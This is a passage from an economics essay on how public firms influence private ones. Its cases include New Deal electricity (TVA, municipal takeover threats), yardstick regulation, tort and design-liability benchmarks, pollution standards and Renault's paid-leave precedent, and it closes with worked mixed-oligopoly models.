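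A threat could work even when officials disagreed about whether to carry it out. At Meadville, Pennsylvania, private companies were building "spite lines" to take customers from a new rural cooperative. John Carmody, an official of the Rural Electrification Administration, said publicly that the agency might finance a generating plant there, but its general counsel told him it would not. According to NRECA, the electric cooperatives' national association, the companies offered the cooperative cheaper power and settled the dispute over the lines before the agency had to decide whether to finance the plant.

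The utilities called the PWA's loans extortion, and Congress eventually restricted the lending. A town could get money for a competing plant only if it had first offered a reasonable price for the company's system and been refused. This made the threat to the company much weaker, because it no longer had to fear losing its whole investment. Suppose its wires are worth $1 million. If the town builds a second set and takes all the customers, the company's wires are worth little more than scrap. If the town has to make a fair offer first, the company can sell for $1 million. It may still cut rates to keep a profitable business.

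These cases show that threats could change a company's behaviour, but not how often they did. Journalists and officials had little reason to record the towns where a mayor talked about a public plant and the company ignored him.

### Measuring the effect of ownership

Economic historians have looked for the effect across many places at once in three studies. Emmons (1993), in *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, compared the New Deal's use of competition with the older policy of regulating each utility as a natural monopoly. He concluded that competition had produced better results. His sources included company statistics and the Federal Power Commission's surveys of typical bills in cities of 50,000 people or more. A typical bill is the charge for a fixed amount of electricity, so it doesn't fall just because customers use more.

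According to Reavis's summary of the article, direct and indirect competition lowered both customers' rates and the companies' monopoly profits. The reform of holding companies, which Congress began in 1935, reduced the holding companies' returns but had no measurable effect on rates, which makes it a less likely explanation for the fall in private rates. "Competition" here covers the TVA, federal loans and the threat of municipal plants together, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

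Emmons (1997), in *Implications Of Ownership, Regulation, And Market Structure For Performance*, separated public ownership from regulation and competition. He used data on utilities in cities of at least 50,000 people for 1930 and 1942, on either side of the New Deal. Simply comparing prices would have been misleading, because price and use affect each other. A low price leads people to use more electricity, and heavy use in turn makes a low price possible. Emmons therefore estimated supply and demand together. In outline, such a model has two equations:

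use = f(price, income and other influences on demand)

price = g(use, costs, ownership, regulation, competition)

If public systems happen to be in cities with heavy demand, the model can separate the part of their low price due to demand from the part due to ownership. Emmons found that public ownership, regulation and competition each lowered prices. They also improved allocative efficiency, meaning that prices moved closer to the cost of supplying a little more power. This is good evidence that ownership affected prices in large cities, but it doesn't directly measure the yardstick effect, because a public system can charge less than private ones without leading any of them to change their rates.

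Kitchens and Jaworski (2017), in *Ownership and the price of residential electricity*, compared public and private prices in 1935 and 1940 at typical levels of monthly use. They covered over 15,000 markets, which accounted for nearly all the electricity generated for American homes. The price difference was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940.

The two sets of results are compatible. Most of the 15,000 markets must have been small towns, where a public plant might have been expensive to run, which would hide any benefit of public ownership. A public system in a large city could spread its costs over more customers. The studies also have different baselines. By Kitchens and Jaworski's first observation in 1935, the TVA had been selling power for a year and the PWA was already lending, so private companies might already have made some of their rate cuts. Emmons's 1930 figures are a cleaner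 baseline but cover fewer places.

### Two explanations for a vanishing gap

If public and private systems charged the same in 1940, this could mean either that the yardstick had worked perfectly or that ownership made no difference. Suppose a private company and a town plant each charged $3 a month for the same amount of electricity. The company might have charged $4 if its town had been unable to replace it, in which case public ownership elsewhere was saving its customers $1 a month. Or the company might have charged $3 anyway, because the state commission or its own falling costs kept the rate there.

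Kitchens and Jaworski favour the threat of public takeover as the explanation for private rates. They describe a "market for ownership", in which a town could switch between private and public supply. In their account, private companies held down their rents (income beyond what they needed to stay in business) because voters who complained about their bills might get the town to take over. Elections and the growth of private supply put similar limits on public systems, which might otherwise have overcharged customers or wasted money.

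Town plants generally paid less tax than private companies and could borrow more cheaply, so with equally good management they should have charged less. If they charged the same, the savings were going into higher costs or the town's budget. Officials knew the savings might be going into town budgets, and in 1936 the Federal Power Commission published a comparison of the taxes, cash contributions and free services that public and private utilities provided.

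Comparing rates between towns may also have hidden a benefit of public ownership. Some towns set up their own systems because they thought the private company's rates were too high. If those towns were expensive to serve, a public plant could have lowered bills considerably and still charged at least as much as a private company in a town that was less expensive to serve.

State regulation could also explain why prices converged. Thirty-seven states had regulatory commissions by the early 1930s, and Emmons found that regulation also lowered prices. If commissions set similar limits everywhere, prices could have converged even if the threat of takeover had little effect. Kitchens and Jaworski say only that their findings are consistent with a market for ownership. The cases from Washington and New York make their explanation more plausible, but can't show that the same thing happened in thousands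 of small towns.

Kitchens (2014), in *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development*, used county data from 1929 to 1955 and found that the TVA had little effect on economic growth in the South. He attributes this to the TVA's institutional history and the contracts it signed to expand its territory. This finding is also hard to interpret as evidence about private rates. If nearby private companies had matched most of the TVA's rate cuts, counties in its area would have had little advantage over their neighbours. But cheap household power might not have mattered much to growth, whatever private companies charged.

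Better evidence would come from comparing places where costs were similar but the threat differed, for example because of state law. In 1930 cities in Ohio, Illinois and Colorado had the right to buy or build a utility and compete with a private one, while in at least sixteen states local control required state approval. If the threat mattered, private companies should have charged less where towns could act freely, after allowing for fuel costs, town size and the strength of the state commission.

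Timing would also help to separate the channels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1939) published electricity prices by city and company for 51 cities from March 1923 to December 1938. Researchers could match a series like this with the dates of PWA applications and local referendums. A company that responded to the threat would have cut its rates soon after a town applied, perhaps only in that town. A company that responded to comparison would have cut its rates after public systems' costs or rates were published, including in places with no plan for a takeover. Falling costs should have lowered rates across a company's territory, whether or not anybody was threatening it.

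The 1959 law that confined the TVA to its existing area provides another test, because it removed the threat of expansion while the TVA's rates remained public. If that threat had been holding down neighbouring companies' prices, those prices should have risen after the law passed, relative to those of similar companies farther away. If comparison with the TVA's rates had been holding them down, the law should have had little effect.

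### The threat when everyone already has service

Most American homes now have a monopoly supplier, so Welton thinks the threat of public power is weaker than in the 1930s, when public bodies could start with farms that had no service.

The contrast with the 1930s is only partial, because Washington and New York already had electric service when politicians threatened their suppliers, and the companies around the TVA fought it in court for years. Threats in such places were credible because cheap federal money was available and the president was willing to promise it. A town that wants to replace its utility today needs a similar source of money, or voters willing to pay for both the purchase and the legal fight.

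Welton gives two further reasons that apply especially to clean energy. In the 1930s the country needed more power plants, so a public one could add to the supply. Today nearly 60 per cent of American electricity comes from fossil fuels, and a public utility that wants to replace them quickly has to close gas plants that are still fairly new, which their owners will resist. Public ownership may even make the problem worse, because a public utility has no shareholders to absorb the loss, so its customers would have to pay for the closed plants.

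The other reason is that public power now has less support from business than the TVA had. The TVA worked with appliance makers, shops and some private utilities to increase demand for electricity, and all of them gained when households bought more. Solar panels and electric cars reduce emissions only by replacing existing products, so much of their makers' gain is a loss for companies that sell fuel or conventional cars. A public utility that promotes these products therefore gains opponents in business as well as supporters.

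Welton therefore suggests looking for work that private utilities have left undone, such as a transmission line along the east coast to collect power from offshore wind farms. New York has already authorised its public power authority to build and own renewable plants. Such projects could give regulators real costs to compare with private developers' bids. They would put much less pressure on household rates, because the local utility would still own the wires and keep its customers.

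## How regulators, courts and legislators use a public example

A public firm can change how private companies behave even when they lose no customers to it and do not fear a takeover. A regulator, court or legislature can treat the public firm's practice as proof that private companies could do the same, and then require them to do it. Economists have developed this reasoning most fully for prices.

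### Pricing one firm from the others' costs

When a commission sets a company's rates from that company's own costs, any saving eventually goes to customers as a lower rate, so the company has little reason to cut costs. Andrei Shleifer's model avoids this by basing each firm's price on the other firms' average cost. The firms in the model are local monopolies with the same technology and demand.

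Suppose three electric companies each sell 100 million kilowatt-hours a year:

| Company | Own cost per kWh | Price (average cost of the other two) | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 cents | 5.5 cents | $1.5 million |
| B | 5 cents | 5 cents | zero |
| C | 6 cents | 4.5 cents | –$1.5 million |

If C cuts its cost to 5 cents, its price stays at 4.5 cents and its loss shrinks to $0.5 million, so it keeps the whole $1 million it saved. Customers of A and B also gain, because A's price falls to 5 cents and B's to 4.5. B now loses money and has to cut its own costs. If the regulator averaged all three companies' costs instead, C's saving would lower its own price by a third of a cent, and C would keep only two-thirds of the money.

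Cutting costs takes money too. Shleifer writes R(c) for the amount a firm must spend to bring its unit cost down to c. A firm that sells q units goes on spending until

–R′(c) = q

The left side is the rate at which spending rises as unit cost falls, and the right side is the number of units the firm sells. A company selling 100 million kilowatt-hours a year saves $10,000 a year for each hundredth of a cent it cuts from its unit cost, so it will spend up to $10,000 a year to cut the next hundredth. A regulator who knew everything about the company would tell it to do the same. In the model, all the firms end up with the same low cost. The regulator also pays each firm a lump sum equal to the average amount the other firms spent on cutting costs, so that it breaks even.

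The result depends on the firms being alike. If C's costs are high because it serves a mountain district, the scheme penalizes it for the terrain. Shleifer suggested estimating how costs vary with conditions a firm can't control and setting each firm's price from its predicted cost, but a regulator can correct only for conditions it can observe.

The firms must also not collude. When the regulator sets each firm's price from the costs the others report, a firm loses nothing by exaggerating its own costs, and all of them gain if they all exaggerate. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two identical firms that face this choice repeatedly, and finds that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth.

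The regulator also has to let C lose its $1.5 million. If C expects a rescue, it has no more reason to economise than it had before. Regulators are tempted to tighten the terms for firms that do well, which gives a firm a reason to hide how far it could cut its costs. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the model in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, comparing firms removes this effect, and long-term contracts keep the comparison going even if the regulator can't promise not to renegotiate them. The paper gives real examples of comparison from electricity, water and telecommunications, and from Medicare, the American health programme for older people, which pays hospitals at rates based on average costs.

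In Shleifer's model of yardstick competition, the regulator needs legal access to every firm's costs and the power to set every firm's price. A government that owns one firm can see that firm's full accounts, but ownership does not let it set other firms' prices.

Public ownership can still help against collusion. Suppose all three companies have costs of 4 cents but agree to report 6. Each then gets a price of 6 cents and an undeserved margin of 2. If C is publicly owned and reports its true cost, the price for A and B drops to 5 cents and their margin halves. A government can also tell its own firm to try something that no private company has tried, which might find a saving that an average of existing costs can't reveal.

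### The tugs without working radios

Many precautions are either taken or not, so an average is no use to a court deciding whether a particular tugboat, for example, should have carried a radio. The court asks whether the precaution was available and worth its cost, and a single firm's experience can provide much of the answer.

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia heading north, each towing three barges loaded with coal. A gale caught them off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. Four other tugs that had set out the same afternoon with similar tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Three of their masters testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but these belonged to the masters and didn't work properly.

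In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, relied largely on custom in finding the tugs unseaworthy. One witness had said that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe concluded that their use was close to universal.

The appeal court reached the same result without relying on the custom. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) pointed out that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, while crews elsewhere brought their own or did without. He held that the tugs' owner could not defend itself by showing that it had done what most owners did, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device, and courts must decide in the end what care requires. A suitable radio cost little, was fairly reliable if maintained, and brought forecasts twice a day that a crew could not get any other way.

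The two judges counted different things, radios on board and radios supplied by owners, so the one careful company was less of an exception than it might seem. Hand could draw on the experience of many masters as well as that of the company. But his rule doesn't depend on how many firms have adopted a device. If the careful company had been publicly owned, its records of what the radios cost and how often they failed would have been good evidence against every other owner on the coast, including owners who had never lost a customer to it.

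Liability can also discourage harm to outsiders, which competition for customers does little to prevent. If courts had made the private firm in the earlier example pay for harm to both customers and strangers, skipping the $10 precaution would have cost it $32 on average. Liability works only when the injured people can show who harmed them and the firm has enough money to pay. It's also slow, and Hand's decision came more than four years after the barges sank.

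### A safer design that already exists

American product liability law applies a similar test to a manufacturer's design. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, set out the test in 1998. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm, and not using it made the product "not reasonably safe".

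The two law professors who drafted that summary, Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, explain that they wanted to put Hand's idea of negligence into plain words. In a 1947 case Hand had reduced it to an inequality. A party is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a working radio costs a tug's owner $200 a year and lowers the yearly chance of losing a $50,000 tow from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents an expected loss of $500, so the owner should have one. An injured person who has only an engineer's sketch of a safer product must persuade a jury about both sides of the inequality. A public firm that already makes the safer product can supply figures for both.

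In New Jersey a manufacturer escapes liability if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product left its control. A public firm's working product would defeat a claim that no such alternative existed, if it was already in use by then. But that wouldn't settle the case, because under the state's model jury instructions, New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-3*, the jury must still decide whether a feasible alternative was reasonable in the circumstances. Most American courts also consider timing and, according to Twerski and Henderson, don't hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable at the time of sale.

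The test also compares versions of a product within one category, so it doesn't cover claims that the whole category is too dangerous to sell. Twerski and Henderson write that American courts have never imposed liability on that ground. An injured person can therefore cite a safer machine built by a public firm, but a public firm's decision that the machine is too dangerous to build at all wouldn't help them meet the test.

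Scholars dispute how widely courts use the test. Twerski and Henderson, defending their own work, hold that in the overwhelming majority of states a classic design claim reaches a jury only with plausible proof of a reasonable alternative design. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the older test, which asks whether the product was as safe as consumers expected. That leaves many states where an injured person may be able to win without pointing to a better design, and where a public example would matter less.

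### Pollution limits based on the best plants

Environmental regulators can use a working example to set a rule for a whole industry in advance, whereas courts look back at one accident. Regulators can do this through a technology-based standard, which limits pollution to what a known technique can achieve. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its limits for new industrial plants on the best system of emission reduction that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Companies can usually meet the limit by any method they like.

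Regulators may need very few plants as proof that a limit is achievable. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the EPA generally based its first round of limits on the average of the best plants in an industry. For the stricter level, called the best available technology economically achievable, it can rely on the single best plant.

Suppose an industry has forty plants. Thirty-nine discharge 10 kilograms of waste for each tonne of product, and one has a filter that cuts this to 2 kilograms. The industry average is 9.8 kilograms, so a rule based on the average would change almost nothing, while one based on the best plant would cut the industry's discharge by nearly 80 per cent.

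A government that owned the fortieth plant could therefore create the evidence for such a rule, even if every private company preferred not to experiment. The private companies could reasonably reply that the public plant was unusual, perhaps because it used cleaner raw materials, or that the filter works but costs too much. The second claim would be hard to disprove if the public plant ran at a loss. The regulator would need separate figures for what the filter cost to install and run.

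### Renault and the length of French holidays

The French carmaker Renault is an example unrelated to price or safety. The government nationalised the company in January 1945, after accusing its founder of collaborating with the Germans. It continued to compete with private carmakers such as Peugeot and Citroën.

French law had given all workers two weeks' paid leave since 1936. In September 1955, Renault agreed to give its workers a third week. Less than six months later, on 28 February 1956, the National Assembly voted to do the same for the whole country, and the measure became law on 27 March. By then the debate had turned to practical details. According to the Conseil de la République's *Bulletin des commissions* (1956), one committee of the upper house considered how workers might split their leave and what to do about seasonal industries.

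The fourth week of paid leave took longer. Renault signed an agreement with some of its unions on 29 December 1962. The state-owned coal mines followed in the spring of 1963, according to the IHS CGT Rhône's *Chronologie de la réduction du temps de travail et des congés payés* (2008), a trade-union history. Many other industries followed in 1964 and 1965. In May 1965 the national employers' federation agreed to four weeks for every industry whose trade association belonged to it. By 1968 about 85 per cent of employees had the fourth week, and in May 1969 a law extended it to everyone.

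In the Assemblée nationale's debate of 2 May 1968, the member presenting the paid-leave bill traced many of the later agreements back to Renault's, but he called the employers' federation's agreement much more important (*Congés payés*, 1968).

It is harder to say how much public ownership contributed. The first two employers in the union chronology were both state-owned, which is some evidence that it mattered. A state-owned company may have worried less than a private one about annoying other employers, who would have faced the same demand once it gave way. And because Renault competed with private carmakers, they could not easily claim that longer holidays would ruin a manufacturer.

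But unions were strong at Renault and in the mines, and the miners won their fourth week after a long strike. Roland Leroy, a Communist deputy, told the Assembly that workers had won the fourth week through their own struggles. Senator Hector Viron (1968), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires sociales*, noted that monthly-paid staff and some others already had a month's leave in 1962, so Renault was extending to its other workers what many office employees already had. The first two weeks had become law in 1936, after a wave of strikes, when Renault was still a private company.

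Economic growth made the concession cheap. Going from three weeks' leave to four cut the working year from 49 weeks to 48, which raised the cost of each hour worked by about 2 per cent. French output per hour was growing by around 5 per cent a year in the 1960s, so an employer could recover this cost in about five months. French employees also worked long weeks, averaging 47 hours in October 1966 against 43 in West Germany.

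According to the Assembly's figures, workers averaged 32 days off a year in France, 32 in West Germany and 33 in Italy, including public holidays and extra days under collective agreements. The comparison is imperfect, because Italy also had large state-owned companies, but it suggests that French workers would have got longer holidays without a nationalised Renault. State ownership probably helps to explain why Renault went first, and may have brought longer holidays sooner, but unions and economic growth explain more of why the others followed.

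The law also did less to spread Renault's example in the 1960s than in 1956, because bargaining had already carried it through the organised industries. The union chronology describes the 1969 law as merely recognising agreements that companies had already made. That was true for most employees, but another 2.3 million, mainly farm workers, service staff and shop workers, had no such agreement. Their unions were weak or absent, so only a law could extend Renault's example to them.

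### When the authority does nothing, or the comparison is unfair

A legislature can ignore a public example for years. In January 1963, within weeks of Renault's agreement, the Communist group first proposed a law on the fourth week of paid leave. The government said in 1967 that it preferred to leave the matter to bargaining, which could take account of conditions in each industry. According to Leroy, the government kept the group's next bill off the Assembly's agenda until April 1968, when the committee that set the agenda overruled it. The government owned Renault throughout this period but did not want to impose the practice on other employers.

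A private firm can also object that the public firm is not a fair comparison. The long dispute over the TVA's costs shows how effective this objection can be against a public firm's prices, which reflect all its advantages in taxes, interest and joint costs. The objection is weaker when only the cost of a single precaution is compared. A $3 million filter costs the same whether customers or taxpayers pay for it, so a public firm can answer most of the complaint about subsidy by publishing that cost separately.

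A difference in mission is harder to deal with, because some of the cost of care never appears in the accounts. Suppose a public firm tests a new product for six months longer than its rivals. The tests cost $1 million, and the firm loses $20 million in sales while it waits. A firm with no duty to earn a profit may record only the $1 million, and a regulator who relied on that figure would badly underestimate what the same delay would cost a private company. When a firm holds back an AI model, lost sales could be most of the cost. But dollar for dollar, they should count for less than spending on tests, because some of the buyers will have gone to a competitor, and a rule that made every firm wait would prevent those losses.

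## Price and output when a public firm competes with private ones

Where customers can choose between sellers, a public firm can affect its private rivals simply by selling more, without help from a regulator or a court. *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989) provides the standard model of such a mixed oligopoly. In it, a public firm lowers the price everyone pays, but its private rivals respond by producing less, and society as a whole can end up slightly worse off.

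### Two firms

Suppose two firms make the same product and together sell Q units. The price at which buyers take all of them is

P = 100 − Q

so each extra unit lowers the price of every unit by $1. A firm that makes q units has costs of q²/2. Its marginal cost is therefore q, which means that the tenth unit costs about $10 to make and the fortieth about $40. The firms choose their quantities at the same time, and each correctly expects what the other will do. The original model adds a fixed cost, but it is the same for every firm and drops out of the comparison.

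Most economists in this field assume that firms choose quantities rather than prices. De Donder (2005) explains in the survey *L'entreprise publique en concurrence* that two firms setting prices for identical goods would compete so hard that they would leave little for a public firm to correct. A quantity can also stand for the capacity a firm builds before it sets its price.

Take two private firms first. Firm 1's profit is

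π1 = (100 − q1 − q2)q1 − q1²/2

If it sells one more unit, it receives the price P but loses $1 on each of the q1 units it was already selling. It expands until what it gains equals its marginal cost:

P − q1 = q1, or P = 2q1

A private firm therefore stops increasing output while the price is still twice its marginal cost. Substituting P = 100 − q1 − q2 gives q1 = (100 − q2)/3. The other firm follows the same rule, so each produces 25 units and the price is $50. Each makes a profit of 50 × 25 − 25²/2 = $937.50.

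Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. With this demand it equals Q²/2, which is $1,250 here. Adding the two profits gives welfare of $3,125.

Now suppose the government owns one of the firms, firm 0, and tells it to maximise welfare. One more unit is worth P to its buyer and costs q0 to make. It also lowers the price of all the other units, but what the sellers lose on those the buyers gain, so welfare doesn't change. The public firm therefore expands until price equals its marginal cost:

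P = q0, or q0 = (100 − q1)/2

The private rival still follows its old rule, q1 = (100 − q0)/3. Substituting this into the public firm's rule gives

q0 = 100/3 + q0/6

so q0 = 40 and q1 = 20. Total output is 60 and the price is $40.

| | Two private firms | One public, one private |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $50 | $40 |
| Output of firm 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Output of the private rival | 25 | 20 |
| Profit of firm 0 | $937.50 | $800 |
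| Profit of the private rival | $937.50 | $600 |
| Consumers' surplus | $1,250 | $1,800 |
| Welfare | $3,125 | $3,200 |

When the public firm expands, the private rival cuts its own output by a fifth, because its most expensive units are no longer worth making at the lower price. It charges less only because identical goods sell at the same price. Buyers gain $550, and the two firms together lose $475.

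Welfare rises by 2.4 per cent. It would reach its maximum of $3,333 if both firms made 33.3 units, where price equals marginal cost for each. The public firm achieves a little over a third of the possible gain. According to *A Mixed Oligopoly Where Private Firms Survive Welfare Maximisation*, the usual models predict modest improvements because they assume rising marginal costs or an inefficient public firm, and both assumptions are open to question.

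### More private rivals

With n private rivals, each still makes P/2 units and the public firm makes P. Total output is P + nP/2, and putting this into the demand equation gives

P = 200/(n + 4)

If all n + 1 firms were private, the price would be 200/(n + 3). With three private rivals, the public firm lowers the price from $33.30 to $28.60. It produces 28.6 units and each rival produces 14.3, whereas four private firms would have produced 16.7 each. But welfare falls slightly, from about $3,889 to $3,878.

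The reason is that the public firm makes too much of the output itself. Its last unit costs $28.60, while a rival could have made one more for about $14.30. The effect of public ownership can be split into two parts. Society gains from the extra output, and this gain would be largest if the firms shared production equally. It then loses part of the gain because they don't:

| Private rivals | Gain from extra output | Loss from uneven production | Change in welfare |
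|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $175.00 | $100.00 | +$75.00 |
| 2 | $103.70 | $92.60 | +$11.10 |
| 3 | $65.20 | $76.50 | –$11.30 |

As the number of private firms grows, competition among them lowers the price and leaves the public firm less to correct. The loss from uneven production also shrinks, but more slowly. De Fraja and Delbono concluded that when there are enough firms, a public firm whose goal is welfare should act as if its only goal were profit. They had called this result "rather paradoxical" in an earlier working paper, *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist* (1986).

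The paradox depends on counting a dollar of profit as equal to a dollar of benefit to customers. With three rivals, customers still gain $329 from the public firm, while the private firms lose $332 and the public firm loses about $8. The net loss is only 0.3 per cent of welfare, so a government that cared slightly more about customers than about shareholders would keep the public firm.

### Different costs and a balanced budget

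If every unit costs the same to make, the result is more extreme. Suppose both firms can make any number of units at $20 each. The public firm expands until the price falls to $20, when the private firm makes no profit on a sale and stops producing. The public firm then supplies all 80 units. Customers get the lowest price that covers the cost of production, but the public firm no longer has a private competitor whose price it can hold down. Poyago-Theotoky's 2024 survey, *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, calls this kind of outcome "rather unsatisfactory". It is one reason the standard model has rising costs.

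Both firms also survive if the public one is less efficient. Suppose the private firm can produce at no cost and the public firm spends c dollars per unit. The public firm still expands until price equals its own cost, so P = c. The private firm sells c units and earns c². With c at $20, the public firm sells 60 units and breaks even, while the private firm sells 20 and makes $400. If the public firm halved its cost, the price would fall to $10 and the private firm's profit to $100. The public firm's cost therefore directly limits what its rival can charge, and the private firm earns more when the public firm is less efficient.

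Such a firm can also do more harm than good. If a private owner would run it at the same cost, the gain in welfare from keeping it public works out at

(100 − 2c)(100 − 8c)/18

which is positive only when c is below $12.50. At $10 the public firm raises welfare from $4,061 to $4,150, but at $20 it lowers it from $3,800 to $3,600, because it is making units at $20 that its rival could have made for nothing. If a private owner could remove the cost disadvantage altogether, public ownership would be worthwhile only for c below about $6. Whether public firms really do have higher costs is unsettled, and Poyago-Theotoky cites studies that point both ways.

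A public firm that gives up profit also leaves the government with less money. Capuano and De Feo (2009), in *On Public Inefficiencies in a Mixed Duopoly*, account for the harm that taxes do to the economy, which makes each dollar raised cost society more than a dollar. In the first example, the public firm earned $137.50 less than it would have earned as a private one. If society loses an extra 30 cents for every dollar of tax, replacing that money costs an additional $41 or so, more than half of the $75 gain.

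Many governments require the firms they own to cover their costs. Cremer, Marchand and Thisse (1989), in *The public firm as an instrument for regulating an oligopolistic market*, built this rule into their model. They began with a fixed number of private firms and asked whether the government should nationalise any of them. Each firm in the model has a fixed cost but extra units cost nothing, so the public firm sells as much as it can without making a loss.

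Suppose there are two such firms, each with a fixed cost of $450. As private firms they would each sell 33.3 units at $33.30. If the government takes over one of them, it can sell 90 units at $5 and just cover its costs. The private firm sells 5 units and takes in $25, far short of its fixed cost. If it has already spent that money, it may carry on for a while, but it will not replace its equipment. Once it leaves, the public firm can sell about 95 units at $4.70. The government then runs a monopoly in a market it meant only to regulate, although customers in this example are better off.

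Cremer and colleagues also assumed that public firms pay their workers more. The extra pay is a transfer from customers to workers, not a loss to society, but the firm has to earn it back. If it came to $40 a unit in the example, the public firm would have to charge more than the two private firms did. De Donder reports that they also found taking over an existing firm is always better for welfare than creating a new one, because a new firm adds another set of fixed costs. Where fixed costs are very high, this is a serious argument against building a new public competitor.

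### Who moves first

In the first example, the firms chose their quantities at the same time. Changing the order, or letting the public firm announce a rule in advance, changes the private firm's response:

| | Price | Public output | Private output | Private profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | $40.00 | 40 | 20 | $600 | $3,200 |
| Public firm moves first | $42.90 | 35.7 | 21.4 | $689 | $3,214 |
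| Private firm moves first | $37.50 | 37.5 | 25 | $625 | $3,281 |
| Public firm promises to fill any gap | $33.30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | $556 | $3,333 |

A public firm that moves first knows that its rival will cut output by one unit for every three the public firm adds. The rival could have made those units more cheaply, so the public firm produces slightly less than it would if both chose at the same time. The price is higher as a result, but production is split more evenly between the firms. With three private rivals, moving first also removes the paradox, because welfare is $3,906, against $3,889 if all four firms are private. The public firm could always have chosen the output of a private firm, so it has no reason to do worse.

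More surprisingly, welfare is higher still when the private firm leads. The private firm knows that the public one will keep its price equal to its marginal cost. If the private firm produces an extra unit, the public firm will produce half a unit less, and the price will fall by 50 cents instead of a dollar. Expansion therefore costs the private firm less, and it produces as much as it would against a private rival.

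Harris and Wiens (1980), in *Government Enterprise*, consider the extreme case of this reasoning. Their public firm works out the best total output for the industry, 66.7 units in this example, and promises to supply whatever private firms do not. The private firm then cannot change the price, which stays at $33.30, so it expands until its marginal cost equals the price. Of the four arrangements, this is the only one in which the private firm produces more than it would in a fully private market.

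The promise has to be believable. If the private firm made nothing, the public firm would need enough spare capacity to supply all 66.7 units, and the last would cost twice its price to make. The public firm also has to know the right target. Harris and Wiens suggested finding it by trial and error, with the public firm raising the target whenever its own marginal cost was below the price. But they admitted that private firms could exploit this method by holding back output. The public firm would then have to make more, which would raise its marginal cost and lead it to lower the target.

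Capuano and De Feo let the firms decide when to move. Two private firms both move early, because each does worse by waiting. A public firm may let its rival move first, which gives the better result. In their two-firm model with constant unit costs, turning the public firm into a profit-maximiser therefore raises welfare only if it also makes the firm more efficient. De Fraja and Delbono's advice for crowded markets is almost the opposite, but the two findings are consistent, because a public firm facing one rival is also beneficial in De Fraja and Delbono's example.

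### Partial ownership

A government can also own part of a firm. In 1998 the economist Toshihiro Matsumura modelled a company, part public and part private, that maximises a weighted average of welfare and its own profit. If the weight on welfare is θ, the company maximises

θW + (1 − θ)π0

In the two-firm example, this leads it to expand until

P = (2 − θ)q0

This is the public firm's rule when θ is 1 and the private firm's rule when θ is 0. Welfare is highest when θ is 0.8. The company then makes 35.7 units, the same output a fully public firm would choose if it could move first.

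Some concern for profit helps because it shifts production from the public firm to a private rival with lower costs. At the fully public outcome, the public firm's last unit costs $40 to make and is worth $40 to its buyer, so society loses almost nothing if the firm doesn't make it. The private rival then expands a little, and its next unit costs only $20. De Donder explains that this argument for selling at least some shares holds for very general cost functions. Matsumura's argument against selling all of them is narrower because it requires the two firms to have the same costs. With three private rivals in the example instead of one, the best weight on welfare falls from 0.8 to about 0.57. Later work covered in Poyago-Theotoky's survey also found that the best degree of privatisation rises with the number of private firms.

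θ is the weight the firm puts on welfare, so a θ of 0.8 does not imply an 80 per cent government shareholding. Matsumura assumed that this weight rises with the government's stake but, as De Donder points out, did not explain how the stake would produce it. A government with 51 per cent of the votes might control the company completely or leave its managers alone.

Stakes in several competing companies can have a worse effect. *The Effect of Mixed Ownership on Competition* (2024) models two firms in which the state owns shares and wants only profit. Each firm then gives its rival's profit a weight equal to the product of the state's shares in the two firms. If the state owned half of each firm in the example, that weight would be a quarter, each firm would cut its output from 25 to 23.5 units, and the price would rise from $50 to $52.90. The government stakes in AI companies that some American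 politicians have discussed could have this effect if officials used their shareholder votes to protect the value of the government's shares. A single public competitor would not, because the government would own no shares in its rivals.

### Free entry and collusion

The examples so far fix the number of firms, except that the public firm in Cremer and colleagues' model drives one out. If private firms can enter and leave freely, a public firm may have no effect on price. Bennett and La Manna (2012), in *Mixed oligopoly, public firm behavior, and free private entry*, proved this for a public firm that maximizes output but must break even.

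Suppose a private firm has a fixed cost of $100 and can then make units for $20 each. Firms enter until there is no profit left, which happens when seven of them each sell 10 units at $30. A firm's revenue of $300 then exactly covers its costs. Now a public firm enters with the same fixed cost but a unit cost of $25. At a price of $30 it earns $5 on each unit, so it has to sell 20 to break even. Two private firms leave, and the other five go on selling 10 units each:

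| | Without a public firm | With a public firm |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 7 | 5 |
| Public output | none | 20 |
| Total output | 70 | 70 |
| Price | $30 | $30 |
| Total cost | $2,100 | $2,100 |

The price cannot stay below $30, because private firms would leave until it rose back to that level. The public firm has higher unit costs, but it saves one fixed cost by replacing two firms, and the two effects cancel out. In a working-paper version, *Mixed Oligopoly and Entry* (2012), Bennett and La Manna add that the result holds only if the public firm's cost disadvantage is not too large.

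They also found that a public monopoly would do better than the mixed market. In the example, a public firm with the market to itself could sell about 74 units at $26.40 and still break even, because customers would be paying one fixed cost instead of six. But this assumes that the monopoly would keep trying to sell as much as possible. The TVA became a monopoly in its own area and was free to raise its rates when its nuclear programme failed.

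Free entry is more realistic in a trade such as road haulage than in an industry where a newcomer must spend billions before its first sale. Where entry takes years, a public firm could hold the price down for a long time before any private firm left.

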